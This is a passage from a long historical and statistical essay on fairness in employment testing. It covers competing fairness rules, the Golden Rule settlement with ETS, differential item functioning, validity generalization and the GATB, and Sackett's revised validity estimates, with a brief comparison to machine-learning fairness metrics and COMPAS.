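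Cole worked through a case in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 openings. A single prediction line for both groups selects 4.5% of the minority applicants, Thorndike's rule selects 13.3%, and Cole's own rule selects 16.4%. She argued that an institution with a poor test should bear the consequences of the test's errors. The objection is that rejected majority applicants bear some of those consequences too, and they did not choose the test either.

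Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that the disagreement was mathematical. He expressed each idea of fairness as a condition on the correlation between group membership and test scores. Call that correlation g, the correlation between group membership and performance p, and the test's validity coefficient v. If the variables jointly follow the bell curve, the conditions are:

- **Cleary's rule:** g = p / v
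- **Thorndike's rule:** g = p
- **Equal scores, on average, for people who perform equally well:** g = p × v
- **No relationship between group and score:** g = 0

With p at 0.20 and v at 0.30, the four conditions require a fair test to have a g of 0.67, 0.20, 0.06 and 0. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well. Oddly, under Cleary's condition, a less valid test must show a larger difference between groups to count as fair. If v is below 0.20, g would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so no such test could meet her condition.

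Thorndike's condition lies between the first and third, but Darlington warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody". He thought institutions should decide openly how much predicted performance they would give up in order to select more people from a disadvantaged group, and build that amount into their choice.

In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined what happens when a rule covers the people rejected as well as those selected. Suppose the insurance company has fewer vacancies and passes 25% of the higher-scoring group and 19% of the lower-scoring group. In each group, half as many people pass as could succeed, so Thorndike's rule holds. But the company rejects 75% of the higher-scoring group when 50% of that group would fail, a ratio of 1.5. It rejects 81% of the lower-scoring group when 62% would fail, a ratio of 1.3. The same rule, applied to rejections, therefore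 makes the company look harsher on the higher-scoring group.

Thorndike's rule also depends on how the employer defines success. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that an employer can make any gap in selection consistent with the rule by choosing a suitable definition. To justify pass rates of 50% and 16%, the insurance company would have to define success as performance that only about one in 3,000 of the higher-scoring group could reach. No court would accept that, but an employer could shift the result somewhat in its favour with a more plausible definition.

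Petersen and Novick concluded that an institution should state how much it values each outcome and choose the policy with the best expected result. This was sound advice, but it required a political judgment, and Congress and the courts never specified how many correct predictions a more equal outcome was worth. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on formulas for fair selection largely stopped after 1976. Cole later wrote that the research had produced "no generally agreed upon method" for deciding whether a test was fair.

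### Do tests predict differently by race?

Cleary's rule stayed in wider use than its rivals, partly because researchers could test it without deciding how to share out jobs. The Uniform Guidelines define unfairness similarly, as a group's lower scores not corresponding to lower performance.

The 1960s theory that a test could be valid for white workers but not for Black workers relied on studies that found a statistically significant correlation only in the white sample. But most of these studies included few Black workers. Suppose a test's true validity is 0.30 for both groups, and a company studies 150 white and 30 Black workers. The correlation will be significant about 96% of the time in the white sample and about 36% of the time in the Black sample. In roughly three in five such studies, a test that works equally well for both groups will therefore appear to work only for white workers.

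*Racial Differences in Validity of Employment Tests* (Schmidt, Berner and Hunter, 1973) found that the published results contained about as many of these cases as chance would produce. That undermined the theory, but small studies also could not show that tests worked equally well for both groups.

Larger studies compared the prediction lines. Critics of testing had worried most that a line based on white students or workers would underestimate how well Black students or workers would do. Cole called that pattern "very rare" in the studies available by 1973, most of which were about college admissions. Later studies found that the SAT slightly overpredicted Black students' grades. Research on employment tests mostly found the same for Black workers' performance ratings, so any bias under Cleary's definition favoured Black applicants.

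Measurement error can produce this result on its own. Suppose the insurance company's test has a reliability of 0.80, and ability predicts performance in exactly the same way for both groups. People from the lower-scoring group who get a given score have, on average, had slightly more luck than people from the other group with that score. If the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation, the difference in expected performance at the same score is

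(0.30 / 0.80) × (1 − 0.80) × 1 = 0.075 standard deviations.

A common line will then slightly overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance, even though neither the test questions nor the job treats anyone differently.

In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) challenged the standard finding. They simulated billions of samples and found that the usual analysis often misses real differences in the slope of the lines and tends to exaggerate overprediction. In *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, Berry and Zhao (2015) corrected for several of these problems and still found that ability tests overpredicted Black workers' performance. The finding has therefore held up fairly well statistically.

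A finding of overprediction is weaker evidence about fairness, because it depends on the criterion, the measure of job performance against which the test is checked. If supervisors underrate Black workers, the test will seem to overpredict their performance even when it predicts their actual work correctly. Comparisons like Cleary's assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" criterion, as Thorndike pointed out in 1971, but no employer has one.

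### The Golden Rule settlement

Test publishers had little control over supervisors' ratings, but they could choose their own questions. A lawsuit in Illinois made ETS change how it chose its questions.

In late 1975 Illinois became the first state to use ETS's new licensing exam for insurance agents. The next year the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the exam sued ETS and the state's insurance director. They argued that the exam discriminated against Black candidates and tested obscure technical points that a new agent did not need to know. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) recounts that a trial court dismissed the case twice before an appeals court revived it. The appeals court held that people could sue ETS if they could show that it knew its tests had a racially disparate effect and did nothing about it.

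A rule like that gives a publisher a reason not to collect the figures. *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989) reports that ETS did not collect or analyse Illinois results by race until the settlement, although its internal guidelines called for research on group differences. Shapiro was Golden Rule's testing expert and the other two were its lawyers, but they cite sworn testimony on this point. Their evidence does not show that ETS was trying to avoid liability, since the practice began before the appeals court ruled.

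The parties settled in November 1984. ETS paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to publish results by race and to follow a new procedure when it assembled the exam:

1. Within each topic, ETS would identify preferred questions. At least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates had to answer them correctly, and the Black and white rates could differ by no more than 15 percentage points. Both limits allowed for sampling error.
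2. It would rank the questions on each topic by the size of the gap, smallest first.
3. It would fill the exam from the top of the list, using other questions only when the preferred ones ran out.

Shapiro argued that if two questions cover the same topic and are equally hard, a publisher has no good reason to use the one with the larger racial gap. ETS's general counsel, Stanford von Mayrhauser, told Toch that inferring bias from different results was "an unwarranted inferential leap". He was right that a gap alone does not prove bias. If fewer Black candidates could afford a preparation course, a good question about insurance law would show a gap because it separated people who had studied from people who had not. But Shapiro's proposal did not require proof of bias. It required only an equally good alternative with less impact, as the third step of a disparate impact case does.

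The evidence on whether the alternatives were equally good is mixed. In the first published results, for 1985, 83% of white and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam, and 74% and 41% passed the accident and health exam. Shapiro and colleagues compare the shares of white and Black candidates who answered each question correctly on several versions of the life exam's general section used in 1986. The average gap ranged from about 9 to 13 percentage points on six older versions, and from about 7 to 10 on the three new versions with complete figures. The questions' average correlation with total scores barely changed, so there is no sign on this measure of quality that the exam got worse.

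Shapiro and colleagues also found that Black candidates' pass rates rose significantly between 1985 and 1987, after allowing for education, while white candidates' did not change significantly. Better preparation could explain part of that rise, because the settlement also required ETS to publish past exams. The exam was also a limited trial of the procedure, since ETS seems to have applied its usual rules for choosing questions before it considered the racial gap.

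*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987), by Linn and Fritz Drasgow, reported a stricter trial of the procedure, using SAT questions. The procedure was ineffective at finding biased questions and could make the test less reliable and less valid. This result may not fully apply to a licensing exam, where ETS could choose among many questions on the same narrow topic, but it was a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use the procedure everywhere.

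After the settlement, Golden Rule's chairman expected students to demand similar safeguards on the SAT, and legislators proposed similar rules for other tests. FairTest's *Employment Testing* credits the settlement with prompting the creation of FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardized tests. Education Week (1985) reported in June that the Justice Department had also accused ETS of racial bias over a different exam, a charge ETS's lawyer called "outrageous". ETS initially said the Golden Rule settlement had "zero legal significance", but later regretted settling. In January 1987 its president, Gregory Anrig, published an article in the American Psychological Association's newspaper titled "'Golden Rule': Second Thoughts".

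### Comparing people of equal ability

The Golden Rule procedure compares everyone in one group with everyone in another. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal measured ability but from different groups succeed on it at different rates. Janice Scheuneman set out the idea in 1979. Researchers usually treat people as equally able if they have similar total scores on the test.

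The standard measure is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. For each band of total scores, a researcher counts four sets of people:

- a = white candidates who answered correctly
- b = white candidates who answered incorrectly
- c = Black candidates who answered correctly
- d = Black candidates who answered incorrectly

With n as the number of people in the band, the ratio is

α = Σ(ad / n) / Σ(bc / n),

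where Σ means adding the results for all the bands. Within a single band, ad/bc is the white candidates' odds of answering correctly divided by the Black candidates' odds. Dividing by n before adding gives larger bands more weight. A result of 1 means that equally able candidates from both groups have the same odds, and a result of 2 means that the white candidates' odds are twice as high.

Take 200 white candidates, of whom 50 have low total scores and 150 have high ones, and 200 Black candidates, of whom 150 have low scores and 50 have high ones. They answer two questions:

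| | Low scorers correct (white, Black) | High scorers correct (white, Black) | All correct (white, Black) | Overall gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 30%, 30% | 90%, 90% | 75%, 45% | 30 points | 1.0 |
| Question B | 70%, 50% | 80%, 60% | 77.5%, 52.5% | 25 points | 2.5 |

For question B, the calculation is

α = (35 × 75/200 + 120 × 20/200) / (15 × 75/200 + 30 × 30/200) ≈ 2.5.

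The Golden Rule procedure would favor question B because its overall gap is smaller. Yet candidates with similar scores do equally well on question A regardless of race, and it separates high scorers from low scorers much better. Question B is harder for Black candidates at both score levels, which suggests that something other than knowledge of insurance affects the answers.

A high odds ratio still does not prove that a question is unfair, because the question might cover a relevant topic that one group has studied less. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains that ETS therefore combines the statistics with people's judgment about the questions. This makes sense, but it gives the publisher discretion that the Golden Rule procedure was meant to remove.

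Shapiro and colleagues identified a deeper limit of all such methods, which use the test's own total score to decide who is equally able. If every question puts Black candidates at the same disadvantage, their total scores will be too low by a similar amount, and no question will stand out. Removing the worst few questions makes a test more consistent but doesn't show that it is fair as a whole. Showing that requires evidence from outside the test, such as job performance, which again raises the problem of biased supervisors.

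Relying on the total score also made the method practical. A publisher can run the calculation on every question soon after an exam, using data it already has. It doesn't need to follow candidates into their jobs, persuade employers to share ratings or choose among the rules of the 1970s. But because the calculation uses no data on job performance, an employer can't show that a test is job-related by pointing out that no questions were flagged.

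### How much did lawsuits contribute?

Researchers, not the courts, developed this method. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their statistic in 1959 for research on disease. ETS was already studying group differences on SAT questions in 1964, the year Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and well before *Griggs*. Cleary and Thomas Hilton published a study of race and individual questions in 1968. *An Item Bias Investigation of a Standardized Aptitude Test* describes how growing concern about bias against minorities had led researchers to devise several methods over the previous decade. Much of that concern came from the wider civil rights movement, which also produced the lawsuits, so the influence of the lawsuits is hard to separate from that of the movement.

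The Golden Rule case probably changed what publishers did more than what researchers knew. In the years just after the settlement, Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer of ETS adapted the Mantel–Haenszel statistic to test questions, and ETS then made it a routine check. *The Origins of Procedures for Using Differential Item Functioning Statistics* (Zieky, 2011) includes the case in its history of these procedures. ETS had a strong reason to adopt a defensible method of its own, since courts or legislatures might otherwise impose the Golden Rule procedure on all its tests. The Illinois exam is the best evidence that research alone was not enough. ETS had researchers who could study group differences, but for nine years it did not collect the data they would have needed.

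### The same conflict in machine learning

Machine learning researchers began a similar search for fairness formulas around 2011 and arrived at several of the same ones. Hutchinson and Mitchell matched these to the earlier formulas from testing. "Equality of opportunity", which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the same as Cole's 1973 rule, and "predictive parity" is the same as Linn's rule. "Equalized odds" requires error rates to be equal across groups, both among people who would succeed and among those who would fail. It is one of the combinations that Petersen and Novick considered in 1976.

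The conflict between these rules became public in 2016 in an argument over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company that made the tool replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both could be right, because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups and the tool's predictions were imperfect. The insurance company's test produces the same kind of disagreement. With a common pass mark, 60% of those who pass in one group would succeed, compared with 56% in the other. But among people who would succeed, 60% of the first group pass, compared with 23% of the second.

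Hutchinson and Mitchell warned that machine learning researchers could repeat the disappointment of the 1970s if they kept adding formulas without saying which values each one served. They also found no machine learning equivalent of differential item functioning, and suggested one. A lender could take applicants whom its model rates as equally likely to repay a loan, and compare their incomes across groups. A large difference would show where to look for a cause, but would not prove bias.

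Choosing a formula has not become easier. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of ways to find such faults in software, describes the "multitude of definitions" as a significant problem, because different definitions can require different checks. Educational testing has moved toward a broader idea. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) defines a fair test as one that yields as much relevant information as possible about every test taker, regardless of irrelevant characteristics. This definition is closer than any of the formulas to what most people mean by fairness, but an employer cannot use it alone to decide where to set a pass mark.

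## Must a test be validated again for every workplace?

From about 1925 until the 1970s, most psychologists believed that a test could predict job performance well in one company and fail in another, even if the two jobs looked identical. They called this situational specificity. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) explains that psychologists attributed it to subtle local differences in what good performance involved, which even a careful job analysis might miss.

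Frank Schmidt helped overturn this belief, so he is not a neutral source. But the civil rights lawyer Patrick Patterson, who disagreed with him, described the same consensus in Gifford's collection. Psychologists kept finding that they could not confirm a test's validity when they used it at another company or even for a similar job. A leading textbook reported that cautious professionals had for decades urged employers to have any selection plan "validated afresh in each firm".

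Federal officials wrote this caution into their rules. Patterson traces it from the EEOC's 1966 guidelines, which emphasized the "particular job", to *Albemarle*, in which the Supreme Court let an employer extend a study to other jobs only if there were "no significant differences" between the jobs. The Uniform Guidelines kept the same approach. They let an employer borrow another employer's study only if, among other conditions, nothing in the new workplace was likely to change the test's validity much. Psychologists then believed that the differences that mattered were too subtle to detect, which would have made it hard for an employer to be sure of meeting this condition.

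The belief was expensive for employers. Kevin Murphy and Daniel Newman, psychologists quoted by DeGeest and Schmidt, compared selection systems before 1977 to a vintage car, "custom built from the ground up" with no assurance that it would run. Many companies also had too few workers for a useful study. A company needs about 120 people in the same job to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a validity coefficient of 0.25.

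### How one validity can look like many

In 1977 Schmidt and John Hunter proposed a simpler explanation. A test's validity might be much the same everywhere, and the studies might disagree because they were small and imperfect.

Suppose twenty insurance companies each give the same test to 68 clerks, and the true correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings is 0.25 in every company. Each company happens to employ a slightly different mix of people, so chance pushes its result up or down. The standard deviation of the results is approximately

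(1 − 0.25²) / √(68 − 1) ≈ 0.11.

About 95% of results will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true figure, or between 0.03 and 0.47. Two of the twenty companies will probably find a correlation above 0.40, and two more will find one below 0.10. With 68 clerks, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so about nine of the companies will report no significant relationship. A psychologist comparing the studies would see a test that apparently works in about half the companies, and might spend years looking for a difference between the two groups that, in this example, doesn't exist.

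An equally good test can also show different correlations in two companies because they measure performance less or more reliably and hire more or less selectively. Suppose that in two very large companies the test would correlate 0.40 with performance if the companies could measure performance perfectly and hire every applicant. The first company's performance ratings have a reliability of 0.80, and its clerks' test scores vary as much as its applicants' scores. It will find a correlation of 0.36. The second company's ratings have a reliability of only 0.50, and because it has hired mostly high scorers, its clerks' scores vary only 70% as much as its applicants' scores. It will find a correlation of 0.21.

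Schmidt and Hunter's remedy was to pool the studies and subtract the variation that chance would produce:

variance of true validities = variance of observed results − variance expected from chance.

They therefore claimed that validity carries over from one workplace to another, and called this validity generalization. DeGeest and Schmidt illustrate it with 16 studies of a clerical test in different organisations. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were significant. Chance accounted for 98% of the variation. After corrections, the average validity was 0.32, with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

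That last figure is less precise than it looks, because 16 studies give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. If the uncorrected validities really differed between workplaces with a standard deviation of 0.05, 16 studies would still look this uniform about a quarter of the time.

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the U.S. Employment Service gave to job seekers, provides a better check because researchers had studied it hundreds of times. If chance causes most of the disagreement, large studies should agree with one another more than small ones do. A National Academy of Sciences committee sorted 755 studies by size in *GATB Validities*, a chapter of its 1989 report. These are the results for the battery's cognitive score:

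| Workers in the study | Number of studies | Validity from 0.11 to 0.30 | Validity of zero or less, or above 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 755 | 52% | 17% |
| More than 100 | 192 | 67% | 7% |
| More than 200 | 81 | 79% | 5% |
| More than 300 | 33 | 85% | 6% |

The pattern strongly supports Schmidt and Hunter on the main point, but validity still varies somewhat. After removing the effect of chance from the 264 newest studies, the committee estimated that true validities averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which would put most jobs between about 0.06 and 0.34.

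### Did lawsuits lead psychologists to pool their studies?

Schmidt and Hunter published their argument two years after *Albemarle*, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a company's study partly because its results were a patchwork that chance could have produced. By then, many employers needed a validity study for legal reasons but could not run a good one, so a method that let them rely on other companies' studies was attractive.

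In a 1973 paper with Berner, Schmidt and Hunter had argued that tests appeared valid only for white workers because the samples of Black workers were so small. Their 1977 paper applied similar reasoning to differences between workplaces. They had therefore practiced the idea on a question that civil rights law had made urgent.

But DeGeest and Schmidt mention employers' "legal reasons" only in passing. They describe social scientists more widely as frustrated that small studies of training courses and social programs kept contradicting one another, and say some had given up hope of accumulating knowledge. Statisticians outside employment testing developed their own methods of pooling studies. Psychologists would probably have pooled theirs without Title VII, though perhaps later and with less interest from employers.

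### Correcting for poor ratings and missing applicants

Pooling shows how much validities vary. Schmidt and Hunter also corrected the average validity for the two kinds of imperfect measurement, to estimate how high validities are.

The first correction is for unreliable ratings:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings).

If the observed correlation is 0.25 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.32. The correction makes sense because the insurance company wants clerks who work well, and a supervisor's random rating errors do not make the test any worse at finding good clerks.

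The second correction is for range restriction, which means that the people in a study have more similar scores than the applicants did. It happens when a company has already turned away the low scorers. If k is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the workers' scores, and r is the correlation among the workers, then

corrected correlation = kr / √[1 + r²(k² − 1)].

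With k at 1.25, the 0.32 rises to 0.39. The two corrections together have increased the original 0.25 by more than half.

Both formulas are sound, but they need figures that researchers often lack. Only 285 of the 755 GATB studies reported the reliability of their ratings. In most of those, the same supervisor rated people twice, about two weeks apart. A supervisor who remembers the first rating will tend to repeat it, so this method makes ratings look more reliable than they are. No GATB study recorded how much applicants' scores varied.

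The correction for unreliability also assumes that supervisors' errors are random. If supervisors share a prejudice against Black workers, their ratings may agree closely and still be wrong, and the formula will not correct for it. Corrections also do not make a small study more informative, because they widen the margin of error along with raising the estimate. If that margin ran from 0.03 to 0.47 before the two corrections, it will run from about 0.05 to 0.69 afterwards.

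### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The Labor Department put validity generalization into practice on a national scale. Hunter analysed 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) for the department. Its technical reports mostly gave validities of 0.5 or higher. If the battery was valid for nearly every job, the Employment Service could use it to decide whom to refer to nearly every employer. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993), the service began using the battery for more occupations in 1981.

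Wider use would also have spread the battery's adverse impact to more jobs. The agency therefore experimented with scoring applicants within three groups, Black, Hispanic and all others, and referring the highest scorers in each. If one group's average were a standard deviation below another's, a score at the lower average would be at the 50th percentile in the first group but at the 16th in the second. This adjustment, which critics called race norming, gave each group roughly the same chance of referral. The Justice Department charged that it was intentional racial discrimination.

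The National Academy committee that examined the scientific claim accepted that evidence from some jobs could support using a test in others. But it estimated the battery's average corrected validity at about 0.30, well below the government's figure. For about 90% of the jobs studied, it put the true validity between 0.20 and 0.40.

Part of the difference came from the corrections. Hunter had assumed that the applicants for any job were as varied as the entire American workforce. The committee objected that few highly educated people apply for minimum-wage jobs and few new high school graduates apply to be managers. The data supported this objection, since the cognitive score had a standard deviation of 53.0 across all jobs but between 45.6 and 49.7 within each of five broad job families. The committee made no correction for range restriction because it had no data on actual applicants. It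 also assumed a reliability of 0.80 for supervisors' ratings, where Hunter had assumed 0.60. Both choices were cautious, and the committee acknowledged that some range restriction must exist, so 0.30 could be too low.

The rest of the difference came from newer evidence. The average uncorrected correlation for the cognitive score was 0.25 in the studies Hunter used and 0.21 in the 264 newer ones. For the battery's measure of physical coordination and dexterity, it fell from 0.25 to 0.13. The committee checked whether the newer studies covered different jobs, used different criteria, included more Black workers, combined several employers or had more range restriction. None of these explained more than a small part of the drop, and range restriction was less severe in the newer studies. The committee called the decline "a mystery" and concluded that employers and researchers needed to keep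 checking the battery in different jobs.

Civil rights concerns helped produce this evidence, because the government had carried out many of the newer studies specifically to collect data on minority workers. On average they were about twice as large as the older ones, so chance affected their results less. Pressure over discrimination may therefore have done more to improve the data than to inspire the theory.

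The Labor Department did not want to use unadjusted scores because of their adverse impact, so it proposed suspending the battery for two years while researchers tried to improve its validity. Before the department issued a final directive, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which banned adjusting scores, using different pass marks or otherwise altering test results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The department then dropped the adjustment and kept the battery. Most state employment services stopped using it for referrals anyway, because unadjusted scores exposed them to disparate impact lawsuits.

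### What courts accepted

In court, employers had more success with a limited version of the argument. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, decided *Bernard v. Gulf Oil Corp* in 1989. Black workers at Gulf's refinery in Port Arthur had challenged the tests the company used to choose trainees for its skilled crafts. Between 1971 and 1980, 97.7% of white test takers passed, compared with 66% of Black test takers. On an older set of tests, which Gulf never validated, the rates were 82.5% and 42.8%.

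Gulf's consultants had tried to validate the newer tests in five crafts. They failed in three because the performance ratings were unusable. Supervisors had given the welders nearly identical ratings, and the two supervisors who rated each carpenter and instrument mechanic disagreed too much. In the other two crafts, the validity coefficients were statistically significant, at 0.32 for boilermakers and 0.22 for pipefitters.

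The trial judge compared the abilities that mattered most in those two crafts with those that mattered in the others, found them closely related, and concluded that the tests were job-related for every craft. The judge also accepted the older tests because they measured similar skills. The Fifth Circuit found this reasoning acceptable and agreed that corrected coefficients could be better estimates than raw ones.

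This claim was narrower than Schmidt and Hunter's. Gulf had analysed each craft and extended its results to similar jobs, whereas they argued that tests of general mental ability were valid for all jobs. The timing also helped Gulf, because the Fifth Circuit ruled six months after *Wards Cove*, when the workers had to prove that the tests did not serve a legitimate purpose. Congress moved that burden back to employers two years later. An appeals court overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, so upholding them does not mean the appeals judges would have made the same findings.

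The workers' lawyers, several of whom came from the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, asked the court to require a validity coefficient of at least 0.30 to 0.40. With a minimum of 0.30, the boilermakers' raw result would have passed and the pipefitters' would have failed. The Fifth Circuit refused to set any minimum. A fixed minimum would have been easy to apply, but it would have made the dispute over corrections decisive, because a correction of the usual size would lift 0.22 above 0.30.

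Patterson, who worked for the same organisation, attacked the broader theory in 1986. He connected it to an old assumption that people's traits stay stable across situations, and noted that many psychologists had come to see behavior as highly dependent on its setting. This is a weak response to the statistical argument. Psychologists had repeatedly failed to confirm a test's validity in a new workplace, but small studies would often fail to do so even if the test worked there. Patterson's legal argument was stronger, because the Supreme Court had said in *Albemarle* that jobs had to be comparable, and lower courts had generally followed that ruling.

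Bryant and Siegel later called for a reassessment of validity generalization because combining groups of workers can create a false correlation, the problem that had come up in *Melendez*. Averaging many studies that combine groups would reduce the effect of chance but not this error. Researchers can answer the objection by analysing each group separately, but most of the GATB studies did not report results by race. In the 72 GATB studies with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers, average validities were lower for Black workers.

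Employers kept using the argument after *Bernard*. The Federalist Society's biography of a former EEOC chief psychologist credits him with successfully defending validity generalization in federal courts in Alabama in 1989 and Georgia in 2001, and against challenges from the EEOC and the Labor Department. Such biographies usually come from their subjects, so this is weak evidence of what the judges decided. The biography also says the Fifth Circuit affirmed his reasoning in *Bernard*, but the court affirmed only the part about similar jobs. It also credits him with drafting both the Uniform Guidelines and the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race.

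### From 0.51 to 0.31

The theory was far more successful among psychologists. The review *Impact of Assessments of Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity* credits it with having "fundamentally changed the science and practice of personnel selection". In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter summarised decades of pooled studies and estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51, among the highest of any method. Other researchers cited that summary more than 6,500 times over the next 25 years.

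In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues cut the figure to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the main problem was the correction for range restriction. Researchers had mostly estimated the restriction from predictive studies, which test applicants and follow the people hired. They then applied the same correction to concurrent studies, which test current employees and make up about 80% of the total. The company has almost never used the test to hire those employees, so there is usually little restriction to correct.

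The table compares the 1998 and 2022 estimates for several methods. The fourth column gives the validity, based on the 2022 estimates, that about 90% of settings should exceed. The last column gives the average difference between white and Black people's scores in standard deviations.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings | White–Black difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
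| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

With a validity of 0.51, about 67% of people in the top half on a test would also be in the top half on performance, compared with 60% at a validity of 0.31. The new figure of 0.31 is close to the National Academy's estimate of 0.30 for the GATB, although the two are not strictly comparable because the Academy's committee assumed more reliable ratings. The committee had warned in 1989 that the government's correction for range restriction lacked support. Its objection was about who applies for jobs and Sackett's was about how studies recruit workers, but both implied that psychologists had been correcting too much. A reviewer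 of the 2022 paper asked Sackett and his colleagues, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago". Sackett called the work a "course correction" in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the industrial psychologists' professional society.

Not everyone accepts the new estimates. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged the advice not to correct concurrent studies. They argued that range restriction in these studies could be substantial under some conditions, such as when the employer originally hired people with a method that closely resembles the test. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but their calculations suggest that the two methods would have to correlate above 0.70 and the employer would have to hire no more than one applicant in ten. They think few of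 the old studies meet both conditions. They are probably right, but the published record can't settle the point because many of the old reports do not describe how the employer had hired its workers.

Another objection is that a single average hides differences between jobs. DeGeest and Schmidt cite estimates from 2006 that range from 0.39 for unskilled jobs to 0.74 for the most mentally demanding ones. Those estimates also depend on large corrections for range restriction. Even if they are too high, ability may matter more in complex jobs, so an employer hiring engineers should not assume that 0.31 applies.

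Newer data point to a lower average correlation for mental ability. The 1998 figure came entirely from studies that are now at least 50 years old. Sackett and colleagues report that Griebe and others analyzed 113 studies from the twenty-first century and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after. Griebe's team suggests that the average fell because manufacturing jobs have become less common and because employers now count teamwork, which mental ability predicts less well, as part of good performance.

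The lower estimates matter in court because a rejected applicant can win by identifying an equally useful procedure with less adverse impact. Sackett and colleagues calculated the combined validity of six common selection methods with and without the mental ability test. Leaving the test out reduced validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. An employer that relies heavily on such a test will therefore find it harder to argue that it has no equally useful alternative, though it can still point to the cost of interviewing many people.

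The re-estimates do not revive the old belief that every workplace has to start from nothing. Sackett and colleagues still value local studies and point to methods for combining them with pooled evidence. Take the insurance company's study of 60 clerks, which found a correlation of 0.15, and suppose that its test and jobs resemble those in the newer GATB studies, where true validities averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The company can average the two figures, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

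(0.20/0.07² + 0.15/0.125²) / (1/0.07² + 1/0.125²) ≈ 0.19,

where 0.125 is the standard deviation that chance produces in a study of 60 people. The margin of error runs from about 0.07 to 0.31. On its own, the study could not rule out a validity of zero. Together with the earlier research, it gives the company good reason to think that the test has some value, but also that the value is small. This supports the Justice Department's 2026 presumption that aptitude tests are related to most jobs, but it does not show that a modest gain in performance justifies passing Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants.

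## Did employers test less, test better or look elsewhere?

Employers whose tests had modest validity and a large adverse impact responded to *Griggs* by paying for studies, dropping the tests, changing what the tests measured or choosing workers some other way. It is much harder to establish how many chose each response, because nobody counted consistently.

### What the surveys can show

Testing was at its most popular just before Title VII. O’Keefe and Vedder (2008), in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, cite a survey in which the share of employers using some kind of personnel test rose from 64% in 1958 to 84% in 1963. The 1964 survey of 473 firms put it at 80%. Later surveys asked narrower questions of different employers:

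| Year | Employers surveyed | Type of test | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Employers in general | Any personnel test | 64% |
| 1963 | Employers in general | Any personnel test | 84% |
| 1980s | Large employers | Systematic skills tests | Up to about a third |
| 1998 | American Management Association survey | Psychological tests | 52% |
| About 2000 | American Management Association survey | Psychological tests | 32% |
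| 2001 | 1,627 personnel managers in the same association | Cognitive ability tests | 20% |
| 2001 | The same managers | Any job skills test | 68% |

Observers reported a decline in testing after *Griggs*, which is plausible. But comparing the 84% with the 20% exaggerates the decline, because the 84% includes firms that gave only a typing test. The 68% is a fairer comparison, though it also has problems. SIOP's *How Many U.S. Companies Use Employment Tests?*, which reports the 2001 figures, notes that the association's members tend to be larger organisations, and it gives no response rate.

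Employers also faced pressures other than the law. By the late 1960s unions were filing more grievances over tests. The drop from 52% to 32% at the end of the 1990s took two years, during which Title VII did not change. Verespej (2005), in *Worker Shortage, Legal Issues Reduce Candidate Testing*, attributes it mainly to a shortage of workers, since a company with few applicants has little use for a test that rejects some of them. (He calls it a 60% reduction, but it is 38%.) If a tight labour market can change test use by 20 percentage points in two years, the surveys cannot show how much of the longer decline was due to *Griggs*.

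### The exam the government gave up

The best-known employer to abandon a test was the federal government. From the mid-1970s, it used the Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE), a written test of general abilities, to fill entry-level jobs in about 118 occupations. Angel Luevano and other applicants sued in 1979. According to figures from the case, about 42% of white test takers passed in 1978, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 5% of Black test takers.

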